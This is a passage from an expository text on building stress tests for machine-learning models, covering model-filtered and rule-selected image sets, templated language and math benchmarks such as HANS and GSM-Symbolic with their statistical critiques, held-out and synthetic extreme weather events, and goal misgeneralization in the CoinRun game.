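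Dataset builders can reduce the remaining unfairness by naming the model they used as a filter, leaving it and closely related models out of the ranking, and reporting scores on the unfiltered pool as well. The unfiltered scores show how common the failures are. The ResNet-50 filter removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs, so a score near zero on the rest doesn't mean that classifiers usually fail on dragonflies.

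### NOOCh and selection by context

The alternative is to choose examples by a rule that doesn't use a model. *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (Madras and Zemel, 2021) did this for NOOCh, a suite of tests in which an object appears without its usual surroundings, or the surroundings appear without the object. The images came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. COCO's annotators had outlined the objects and written five captions for each image, and a later project had outlined backgrounds such as grass and sky.

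One of their two rules looks for background cues. Let Y be the object to detect and C something else in the picture. Madras and Zemel calculate

A(C, Y) = E[Area(C) − Area(Y) | Y is present],

where an absent object has an area of zero. The value is high if C usually appears with Y and fills more of the picture, which should make it easier to spot. They treat C as a cue when A(C, Y) exceeds 0.05. This gives sensible pairs, such as road for cars and grass for cows. A "hard positive" then contains the object but little or none of any of its cues, such as cows standing on pavement. A "hard negative" contains a prominent cue but not the object, such as a street without cars.

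The other rule uses the captions to estimate the gist of a scene. A program converts each picture's captions into a list of numbers and compares it with the average for training pictures that contain the object. A picture with the object but an unusual gist is a hard positive, and one without the object but with a typical gist is a hard negative. The two rules can disagree. A photograph of a giraffe with cows in the grass behind it is a hard positive for "cow" under the gist rule but not under the background rule, because the picture contains grass.

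Madras and Zemel scored models by how likely they were to rank a random picture with the object above a random picture without it. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. They compared ordinary training with Group DRO, which focuses training on the group of pictures with the worst results. They also included Waterbirds, an older test made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds.

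| Test | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.691 | 0.929 | 0.238 |
| NOOCh, background rule | 0.865 | 0.911 | 0.046 |
| NOOCh, gist rule | 0.826 | 0.849 | 0.023 |

Group DRO appears to improve robustness a lot on Waterbirds but only a little on NOOCh. Its groups combined the object with the object's strongest background cue, so they matched the shift in Waterbirds almost exactly but the change in scene gist in NOOCh only loosely. Selecting examples by a rule avoids favouring models that differ from the one used as a filter, but it can still favour a training method that uses the same information as the rule.

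Selection by rule also needs detailed annotations, and it can find only the kinds of oddity that those annotations describe. Madras and Zemel accept that people will find some unusual cases only by looking at the pictures. The selected pictures may not be unusual, either. The background rule classed 1,539 of the 2,585 test pictures with cars as hard positives, so it treated most cars as "out of context". Annotation mistakes can also collect in the set, because an ordinary picture of a cow in a field becomes a hard negative if annotators missed the cow.

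NOOCh also depends partly on models. Annotations determined which pictures were hard, but Madras and Zemel chose the objects by training classifiers on 171 candidates and keeping 12 for which the hard pictures increased the loss most. The suite therefore shows where context caused trouble for those classifiers, and its average would overstate the trouble across all 171 objects.

A dataset builder can use a model's errors to find a rule for choosing examples, then apply that rule regardless of which examples the model gets wrong. For example, models' errors on ImageNet-A suggest that classifiers rely on wood to recognise nails. The builder could collect photographs of nails on other surfaces, keep them whether or not models classify them correctly, and compare accuracy on them with accuracy on nails in wood. Naik and colleagues arrived at their stressors in much the same way.

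## Generating test problems from rules

In language, mathematics and programming, a dataset builder who suspects that a model relies on a particular shortcut can use a short program to generate examples that expose it, along with their answers, instead of searching for them. The program fills in a template, which consists of a text with blanks, a list of allowed values for each blank, conditions that the values must meet together, and a formula for the correct answer. For example, the text might be "Ann has *a* apples and gives away *b* of them. How many are left?", where *a* and *b* are whole numbers from 1 to 100, *b* is at most *a*, and the answer is *a* − *b*. This template yields 5,050 problems.

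Templates are useful for testing language models because developers rarely publish the training text, and it is too large for anyone to read through. A tester can't be sure that a published question is new to a model, but can fill a template with newly drawn numbers after the model's training has ended. The resulting question is still only partly new, since the model may have seen the same wording with other values.

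### HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used templates to build HANS, a test of natural language inference. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI took three shortcuts, each of which gives the answer "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats parts of the premise.

| Shortcut | What it assumes a premise entails | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from the premise's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
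| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. In about half of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, which a model could learn as a separate cue.

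For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, because a model could otherwise reject a hypothesis such as "The book read the student" just for being absurd. Where a template depended on a verb's grammar, they used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the training data.

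BERT, the strongest of the four models tested, scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it scored about 98% where the shortcut works and 12% where it fails, or 55% overall. The other three models averaged between 1% and 6% where the shortcut fails and about 50% overall. These models answered "entailment" almost every time. Guessing between HANS's two answers, "entailment" and "non-entailment", would also score about 50% overall, but it would score about 50% on both kinds of pair. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

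Some of the pairs are hard for people too. Crowdworkers averaged 76% and three linguists 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so the shortcuts don't explain their mistakes. The models' scores can vary widely between training runs.

### One problem from GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 test problems in GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, and generated 50 versions of each. They marked the names and numbers that could change, set a range for each number and added conditions, such as requiring a division to come out whole. They read ten samples from every template and rechecked any problem that fewer than two models solved.

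One of their problems is about a phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The question is how much a 60-minute call costs. If each of the first k minutes costs a, each later minute costs b and the call lasts n minutes, the answer is

ak + b(n − k), with b < a and k < n.

The table shows each kind of change applied to this problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote the added clauses, and the other changes are illustrations of their method.

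| Change | New text | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 | $31 |
| New name | A hotel room phone replaces the phone booth | The same | $31 |
| New numbers | $0.90 a minute for 20 minutes, then $0.40; the call lasts 50 minutes | 20 × 0.90 + 30 × 0.40 | $30 |
| One clause removed | The price never drops | 60 × 0.60 | $36 |
| One clause added | After 25 minutes the price drops again, to $0.30 | 10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 | $24 |
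| Two clauses added | A bill above $10 also gets a 25% discount | 24 × 0.75 | $18 |
| Irrelevant statement | The caller talks about the weather for five minutes | The same as with no change | $31 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues call the set with irrelevant statements GSM-NoOp, after "no operation". A model that subtracts the five minutes of weather would answer $28.50. They tested 25 models from 2024 or earlier, giving each one eight solved examples before every problem.

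| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Added clauses hurt the small models badly but hardly affected o1-preview, an early reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering. Irrelevant statements hurt every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Even when the eight solved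 examples were versions of the same problem without the irrelevant statement, Llama3-8B did no better. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating solutions from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

### Which falls survive the statistics

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that most of the falls caused by new names and numbers could be chance. A model whose true accuracy is p will score within about two standard errors of p on n independent questions, where the standard error is

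√(p(1 − p) / n).

Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 88.0% on the 100 original problems to 82.1% on the new ones, a drop of less than two standard errors (about 6.5 points). When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new problems, and one, Llama3-8B, did significantly better. A comparison across seven largely unrelated models gave weak evidence of a general fall in accuracy.

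Even these few results are doubtful. Mirzadeh and colleagues list a score of 74.6% on the new problems for both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B, although the two scored 61% and 74% on the originals. The base version's apparent improvement may be a copying error. The two versions of Gemma-7B also share a score, and one of them had one of the three significant falls.

The same objection applies to Mirzadeh and colleagues' argument that the wider spread of scores on problems with added clauses is a sign that pattern matching had become harder. The formula gives a standard error of 3 points at 90% accuracy and 5 points at 50%, so the spread should widen as accuracy falls towards 50%, whatever causes the fall.

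Ivanova and colleagues also found that a template could make a problem harder by using larger numbers. One original problem had 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls. Its template drew the total from between 100 and 500 and the number of balls from between 85 and 200, so it could never reproduce the original. They used the error rates they had measured on plain additions to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller numbers. For Llama3-8B, the difference was less than one percentage point.

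Mirzadeh and colleagues had checked the arithmetic and thought errors were too rare to matter. In Gemma2-9b-it's solutions, 98.9% of the written equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. The difference is small, but over a problem with four equations it would lower accuracy by about two percentage points.

They also replied that someone who understands a problem should solve every renamed version of it, so any variation in performance counts against the model. They accept that the drops in accuracy are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions. Their reply is a fair argument about consistency, which a contrastive test can measure, but it doesn't show that average accuracy fell.

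Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the open models again with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. If p is the chance of a correct answer to a problem from template t, their fuller model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + u_t + β₁V + β₂γ.

Here u_t is how easy the template is, V is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and γ is the sum of log₁₀ n over the whole numbers n in the text. A negative β₁ means the model does worse on new versions even after allowing for the size of the numbers.

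Without γ, eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions, more than the one or so expected by chance at the 5% level. Adding γ made the drop insignificant for four of the eight. Just rewording the solved examples in the prompt did the same for six of the eight, which suggests that the drops also depended on the prompt. Długosz and colleagues tested only models with under 30 billion parameters and no recent ones, so their results don't show how current models behave. For the older models, new names and numbers probably did lower some scores, but much less generally than *GSM-Symbolic* claimed.

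### Irrelevant statements that might matter

Ivanova and colleagues found the drop in accuracy on GSM-NoOp statistically significant for every model, and it is far too large for arithmetic slips to explain. But this result depends on the added statements being truly irrelevant, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release the dataset.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, describes an attempt to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to avoid ambiguous statements and wrote 945 usable ones, each for a different problem. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of them irrelevant. One rejected statement was that an item had been on sale for €12 last month, which leaves a reader unsure which price to use. One accepted statement was about a discount on 50 or more anchors, in a problem about a smaller order.

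GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy on the full set as models had on the original GSM-NoOp. On the 117 approved problems they lost between zero and two points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. Better models can't fully explain this small loss, because the GPT-4o tested was the version current in 2024, so the content of the statements must matter.

But the filter may have made the test too easy. In a reversal of adversarial filtering, it kept the statements that a model could identify as irrelevant, and other models can probably identify the same ones. The post reports a similar result with a second model as judge, but the two judges agreed only modestly, and 117 problems are too few to rule out a loss of a few points. Human judges would be a better check.

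Some of the original failures were plain mistakes, such as not counting small kiwis as kiwis. In another problem, o1-preview cut every price by 10% because prices had been lower last year, although the question asked what the buyer should pay now. Irrelevant statements therefore sometimes misled models from 2024, but nobody outside the original team can tell how much of the fall in accuracy came from such mistakes and how much came from reasonable readings of unclear problems.

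### Newer sets for reasoning models

Altered versions of mathematics problems go back at least to SVAMP in 2021, according to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Reasoning models now solve nearly all ordinary school problems, so dataset builders have moved to harder material. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) presents PutnamGAP, which contains 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university competition, and 5,255 altered versions, five for each problem. It warns that two models can lose the same amount of accuracy for different reasons.

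*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) starts from olympiad problems whose solutions annotators have written out as chains of symbolic steps. A program can then rename the variables, move the same mathematics to another setting, or add typing errors or distracting information. It can also remove a necessary premise, and the model should then notice that the problem has no solution. The organisers report that such changes lower the accuracy of frontier models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changes the form of a problem's text but not its mathematics, and gives the model the rule for decoding the text.

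Another way to make a familiar task unfamiliar is to change the programming language. For *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems and asked models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which programmers invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. In Whitespace, for example, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, and a program in Shakespeare reads like a play. All five can in principle express any program that Python can. An interpreter runs each answer, which must pass all six test cases.

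Sharma and Chopra tested five models from 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models received the language's documentation. In some conditions, they also received examples with solutions or had up to five attempts with feedback.

| Language | GitHub repositories tagged with it | Best score by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
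| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The best score was 11.2%, or nine problems out of 80. Three solved examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. As a control, the Python and JavaScript scores show that the problems themselves were not too hard.

The scores don't show that unfamiliarity caused the whole drop, although Sharma and Chopra conclude that it did. These languages are also awkward by design. Brainfuck has eight commands and no instruction for addition, so a program adds two numbers by repeatedly lowering one and raising the other. It also reads input one character at a time, so it must first assemble "27" from its digits. The scores also don't consistently rise with the number of repositories. The models did better in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, which has far more repositories.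 A limit of 32,000 tokens per reply may also have cut some attempts short.

A better control would be an invented language that is as easy as Python but looks different, such as Python with every keyword and symbol replaced. If the models failed in that language, it would be stronger evidence that they depend on familiar code. Similarity to known languages seems to help. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which solved examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python.

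### Faults to check for in a generated set

A program that generates problems needs explicit conditions to keep them plausible. Without the right ones, it can produce a problem that shares sweets among seven and a half children or gives a toddler 200 bouncy balls. It can also produce problems with no answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), for example, included some river-crossing puzzles that were impossible to solve. A second program that solves each problem by a different method can catch wrong formulas and impossible items. Human readers should check for ambiguous wording in samples from every template, including ones with the largest and smallest allowed values.

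Changes in difficulty are easier to miss because every answer is still correct. The toy problem's larger numbers, the extra steps in the phone-call problem and Brainfuck's missing addition command all made the tasks harder as well as less familiar. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve 86% of three-step problems but only 74% of six-step ones, even if it reasons the same way on both. A dataset builder can keep the original values inside the new ranges, let the model use a calculator, and compare stressed problems with ordinary ones that need the same number of steps.

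A model can also learn the style of a generated set. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs in the style of HANS to the training data, and most of their models then did very well on HANS. They repeated the experiment without some templates to find out what the models had learned. BERT had originally scored 100% on passive pairs where "entailment" was correct, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", but it scored 0% after training without that template. The training data still contained passive pairs with the opposite answer, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment". Some of the learning did carry over, because BERT improved on another group's pairs about comparisons. Builders should still keep some templates secret, because testing on new sentences from a published template can't reveal whether a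 model has only learned that template.

Finally, thousands of problems from a few templates contain less information than their number suggests. If N problems come from templates with m versions each, and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on two versions of the same template, the set is worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent problems. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 problems with 50 versions per template. If ρ were 0.5, they would be worth about 196. Generating another 5,000 from the same templates would add almost nothing, while 100 new templates would double the figure.

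## Simulating extreme events or withholding them from training

A template can produce thousands of arithmetic problems because a formula supplies every answer. Hurricane test cases can't be generated this way because no formula gives a hurricane's course, and the strongest hurricanes are too rare to collect in large numbers. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) counted only 20 storms worldwide from 2018 to 2023 that met their definition of Category 5, the strongest class.

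To test a model on extreme events, a dataset builder can withhold known events from the training data or create new ones with a simulator or a generative model. Withheld events are real and have recorded outcomes, but the builder has to retrain the model without them. Simulators and generative models can produce many more events, but someone has to show that these are realistic.

### Removing strong cyclones from the training data

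Sun and colleagues tested whether an AI weather model can forecast storms stronger than any it was trained on. Their model, FourCastNet, takes a snapshot of the world's atmosphere, predicts the snapshot six hours later and uses that prediction as its next input. They trained it on 1979–2015 data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so Sun and colleagues removed snapshots in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly removes storms of Categories 3 to 5. They also removed the two snapshots before each of these snapshots, because FourCastNet trains on predictions up to two steps ahead and the strong storms would otherwise have stayed in the training data as prediction targets.

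Removing the snapshots with strong storms cut the training data by a quarter, which might have harmed the forecasts by itself. As a control, Sun and colleagues trained another version on a set of the same size that kept all the strong storms and left out other snapshots at random. Two more versions each left out strong storms from only one ocean basin. They trained every version from five random starting points, for a total of 25 models.

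The test covered 20 storms whose pressure had stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Each model made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions.

| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random snapshots without strong storms | About the same |
| Strong storms throughout the tropics | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
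| Strong storms in the western Pacific | All Pacific test storms intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic | All Atlantic test storms intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles an hour within a day in 2023, is a clear example of the failure. Nearly all the forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5, about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms had Lee weaken at first and then slowly recover, with its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster using that version would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

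When Sun and colleagues started forecasts from storms that were already strong, this version predicted that the storms would weaken. Its scores on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the Category 5 storms didn't reveal this problem, because they were about as good as the full version's.

The training data without strong tropical storms still included storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. These didn't help, probably because they work differently. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from rising moist air, and their winds strengthen much more consistently as pressure falls. Strong tropical storms in another ocean did help. The version trained without strong Pacific storms matched the full version on three of 13 Pacific test storms. It did worse on the rest, possibly because the Pacific made up about half of the removed samples, which left few strong storms to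 learn from.

The general comparison is

Δ = L(f_withheld, E) − L(f_control, E),

where L is the average error on the extreme events E. A large Δ, with little difference on ordinary events, shows that the model needed extreme examples and could not extrapolate from milder ones. The builder should remove anything that works in the same way as the test events, wherever it occurred, because a hurricane in another ocean can serve as a training example.

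This test requires a lot of computing. Each model took about a week on four graphics processors, so the 25 models used about 700 processor-days. The test also evaluates the training method rather than the model people will use, which will have trained on all the known storms. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because they learn in much the same way, but they tested only FourCastNet and only cyclones.

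### Record heat, cold and wind

An option that takes fewer resources is to test finished models on later events that exceeded everything in the training period. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues did this for the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first version released in August 2025). They divided the world's land into grid cells and found each cell's highest and lowest temperature and strongest wind for each calendar month over 1979–2017. The weather in 2020 broke the heat records 162,751 times, the cold records 32,991 times and the wind records 53,345 times. One heatwave can account for many of these cases because it covers many cells and lasts for days.

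Across all of 2020's weather, the AI models mostly did better than HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), but HRES did better on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit near the most extreme training value.

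In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues objected in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that this comparison was unfair. Zhang and colleagues' AI models each give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that tomorrow is equally likely to reach 34°C or 40°C, and that the record is 38°C. The best forecast by squared error is 37°C, so the model never predicts a new record, even though there is a 50% chance of one. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes predict 40°C.

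This could also explain why the errors grow with the margin. A forecast of the average will be furthest below the outcome on the days that turn out hottest, even if the model has no difficulty with extremes. Because choosing cases by their outcome can favour models that exaggerate, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. Averaging alone doesn't obviously explain that result.

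Wessel and colleagues instead tested AI models that produce many possible forecasts, and compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts. They used heat on land in 2022. The Brier score measures how well forecast probabilities pᵢ match outcomes oᵢ, which are 1 if a record fell and 0 if it didn't:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

| System | Reduction in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast, over all forecast lengths |
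|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| The same, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |

The statistically corrected ensemble missed as few records as the AI models partly because it predicted too many. About 72 records were set for every 100 it predicted, compared with about 97 for WeatherNext2.

The ranking also depended on which dataset Wessel and colleagues used as ground truth. ERA5 contains 622,799 record cases for 2022, and the analysis from which ECMWF starts its high-resolution forecasts contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The results above use ECMWF's analysis. When judged against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble sometimes did better on records. The AI models again did better when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with Brier scores 7–19% lower than the physics-based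 ensemble's.

For heat records, this is good evidence that AI models as a class are not worse than physics-based ones. It doesn't overturn the cyclone experiment, because Sun and colleagues removed comparable storms from the whole tropics, while a model tested on a local heat record may have learned from similar temperatures elsewhere. A record for London in July may be an ordinary temperature in Madrid. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because similar storms had occurred in other places. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines that rainfall as an event new to its region.

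AI models still have trouble predicting how strong cyclones will be. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested ensemble models on 178 cyclones. One of them, FGN, predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but its peak winds were usually too weak. Averaging across forecasts can't explain this, because Chalumeau and colleagues took the peak wind from each forecast before averaging. The ERA5 training data may be partly responsible, since it understates the strongest winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model also trained on a cyclone database, and reports that it predicts intensity better than specialised regional models.

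### Making extreme events

In a conventional driving simulator, the builder places cars, people and obstacles, and rules for motion and light determine what happens and what the cameras record. The simulator also supplies the labels, because it stores every object's position. Its weakness is the appearance of its images, which misled the roadside detector trained on images from a game engine.

Generated video can look more like a real road. The Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026) generates camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. A simulation can begin with a recording of a real event and continue with generated images. Waymo's examples of simulated events include a tornado and a meeting with an elephant. Waymo says it can explore situations its cars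 have never encountered because Genie 3 was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

Waymo's description of its own tool shows which scenes the company can generate, but it doesn't establish that a generated elephant moves and reflects laser light like a real one, or that it causes the same mistakes in the driving software. The Decoder also reports Waymo's figures of nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads and billions in simulation, but these totals don't establish any of this either.

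Another method makes small changes to a real event. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with the weather that produced Hurricane Fiona in 2022, which moved north over the Atlantic. They searched for small changes to the starting conditions that would make a weather model produce a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the American coast in 2012. The search measures how far the forecast is from the desired outcome, calculates which changes would reduce that distance, and repeats. The resulting storm followed a track like Sandy's, but its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower. They found similar storms by altering four other hurricanes.

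The small changes help keep the starting weather plausible. Whether the resulting storm is plausible depends on the weather model, whose output also serves as the correct answer in tests of other forecasters. If the model makes the storm too strong, a correct forecast will count as an error. A dataset builder can reduce this risk by running the altered starting conditions through several independent physics-based models and keeping only the storms on which they roughly agree.

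### Choosing how extreme an event should be

Stress tests need ordered levels of severity, and "a very wet day" doesn't define one. Bhatia, Jain and Hooi (2021), in *ExGAN*, let the user set the level as a probability. The user chooses a measure of extremeness, E(x), such as the total rainfall on a map x, and a probability τ. The program then generates a map x′ such that

P(E(x) > E(x′)) ≈ τ,

where x is a random real day. For a flood that occurs on average once in 100 years, τ is 1/36,500.

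ExGAN uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network generates samples and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. An ordinary GAN mostly produces typical days. Bhatia and colleagues therefore shift the training set towards extreme days. In each round they train a GAN, keep a smaller share of the real days, always the wettest, and fill the gaps with the wettest generated ones. If each round keeps a share c of the real days, then after k rounds an event with probability τ in the original data has probability

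τ′ = τ / cᵏ.

They used c = 0.75 and k = 10, which turns a 1-in-1,000 day into roughly a 1-in-56 day. To convert τ′ into an amount of rain e′, they fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard formula for the far end of a distribution, and solve

1 − (1 + ξe′/σ)^(−1/ξ) = 1 − τ′,

where σ sets the scale and ξ how slowly the probability of larger values declines. Another GAN, trained to produce maps with a requested total, then generates the map.

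Bhatia and colleagues trained ExGAN on daily rainfall in the United States from 2010 to 2016. The total rainfall in its maps differed from the requested total by about 3% on average. ExGAN generated 100 maps in 0.002 seconds at every level of rarity tested. An ordinary GAN, run repeatedly until it generated a map that was wet enough, did not produce a 1-in-1,000 day within an hour.

The rarest levels rest on very little evidence. A 1-in-10,000 day occurs about once in 27 years, so seven years of data probably contain none. After ten rounds, only about 144 real days remain in the training set, and the other 94% of the maps are generated. The test set contained later days wetter than 95% of the training days, so it can support claims about 1-in-20 days but hardly about 1-in-10,000 days. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't give theoretical guarantees, and warn of harm if the samples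 are unrepresentative.

Matching the total rainfall also doesn't guarantee a realistic flood, because the same amount of rain could fall as drizzle over half the country or as a cloudburst over one city. Bhatia and colleagues shrank each map to 64 by 64 points, so each point covers about 50 by 65 kilometres, which is too coarse to show many flash floods.

Gu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Beyond the Norm*, survey synthetic data for rare events and sort the ways of judging it into eight groups. These include whether the values have the right distribution, whether extremes occur together as they do in reality, and whether the data help with a practical task. They recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for extremes, among other measures. It finds the largest gap between the shares of real and synthetic values that lie below any given point:

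D = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|.

But this test can overlook that extremes are missing entirely. If the synthetic data match the real data perfectly up to the 99th percentile and contain nothing beyond it, D is at most 0.01, while the usual threshold for a significant difference is about 0.06 with 1,000 values in each set. The t-test, which compares averages, has a similar weakness. Wasserstein distance, which averages the gaps between matching percentiles, accounts for how far off the missing values are. Gu and colleagues describe versions that use only values above a chosen cutoff, which suit a stress test better.

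Researchers can check how similar synthetic data is to real data only up to the most extreme real events. Gu and colleagues also focus on synthetic data for training, where the practical question is whether it improves a model. Someone building a stress test needs to know whether the model fails on synthetic events for the same reasons as on real ones. Gu and colleagues list only two works for practical tasks.

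### The agent that ran past the coin

In a simulation, a tester can also move one object and watch how an agent (a program that chooses a series of actions) responds. Di Langosco and colleagues did this with CoinRun, a simple video game, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so running to the end earned the same reward as collecting the coin.

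Di Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent could still avoid the dangers, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its skill but used it to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end.

The share of coins collected can be misleading, because an agent can collect the coin without seeking it. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports that an agent trained in this way collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent hadn't sought the coin, and its small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

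| What the agent does | Skill | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves its route to collect the coin | Kept | Coin |
| Collects a coin on its way to the end | Kept | Unclear |
| Passes a reachable coin and finishes the level | Kept | End of the level |
| Dies or gets stuck | Lost | Unclear |

Suppose two agents each collect the coin in 60% of levels. The first dies in the remaining 40% and needs more practice at surviving. The second never dies but ignores any coin that isn't on its route, and more of the same practice would only make it better at reaching the wrong place. A tester should therefore report how often the agent survives and, among the levels it survives, how often it collects the coin. Only levels where the coin requires a detour should count towards the second score.

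More varied training reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could collect coins placed anywhere. Stress-test builders should therefore look for things that always occurred together in training, such as the coin and the end of the level, and separate them.

### Matching simulated cases to real ones

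CoinRun is a game whose designers could define its rules, so the simulation was the real task. Anyone who builds a simulator for driving or weather forecasting has to show that failures in the simulator correspond to failures outside it. The most direct way is to recreate real cases in the simulator and run the same model on both versions.

For a system that only recognises objects, the builder can recreate road recordings in the simulator, copying the position of every object, the light and the weather. Recordings are not enough for a system that steers, because a recorded pedestrian can't react when the car brakes. The builder can instead drive the car through staged scenes on a closed track and reproduce those scenes in the simulator. The people who rebuild the scenes shouldn't know how the car performed, or they may adjust details until the simulated results match the real ones. Repeating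 each run several times shows how often results differ by chance.

The builder should then compare the results case by case. In this invented example, the model fails in 10% of 200 cases in both versions:

| | Fails in the simulator | Passes in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in reality | 12 | 8 |
| Passes in reality | 8 | 172 |

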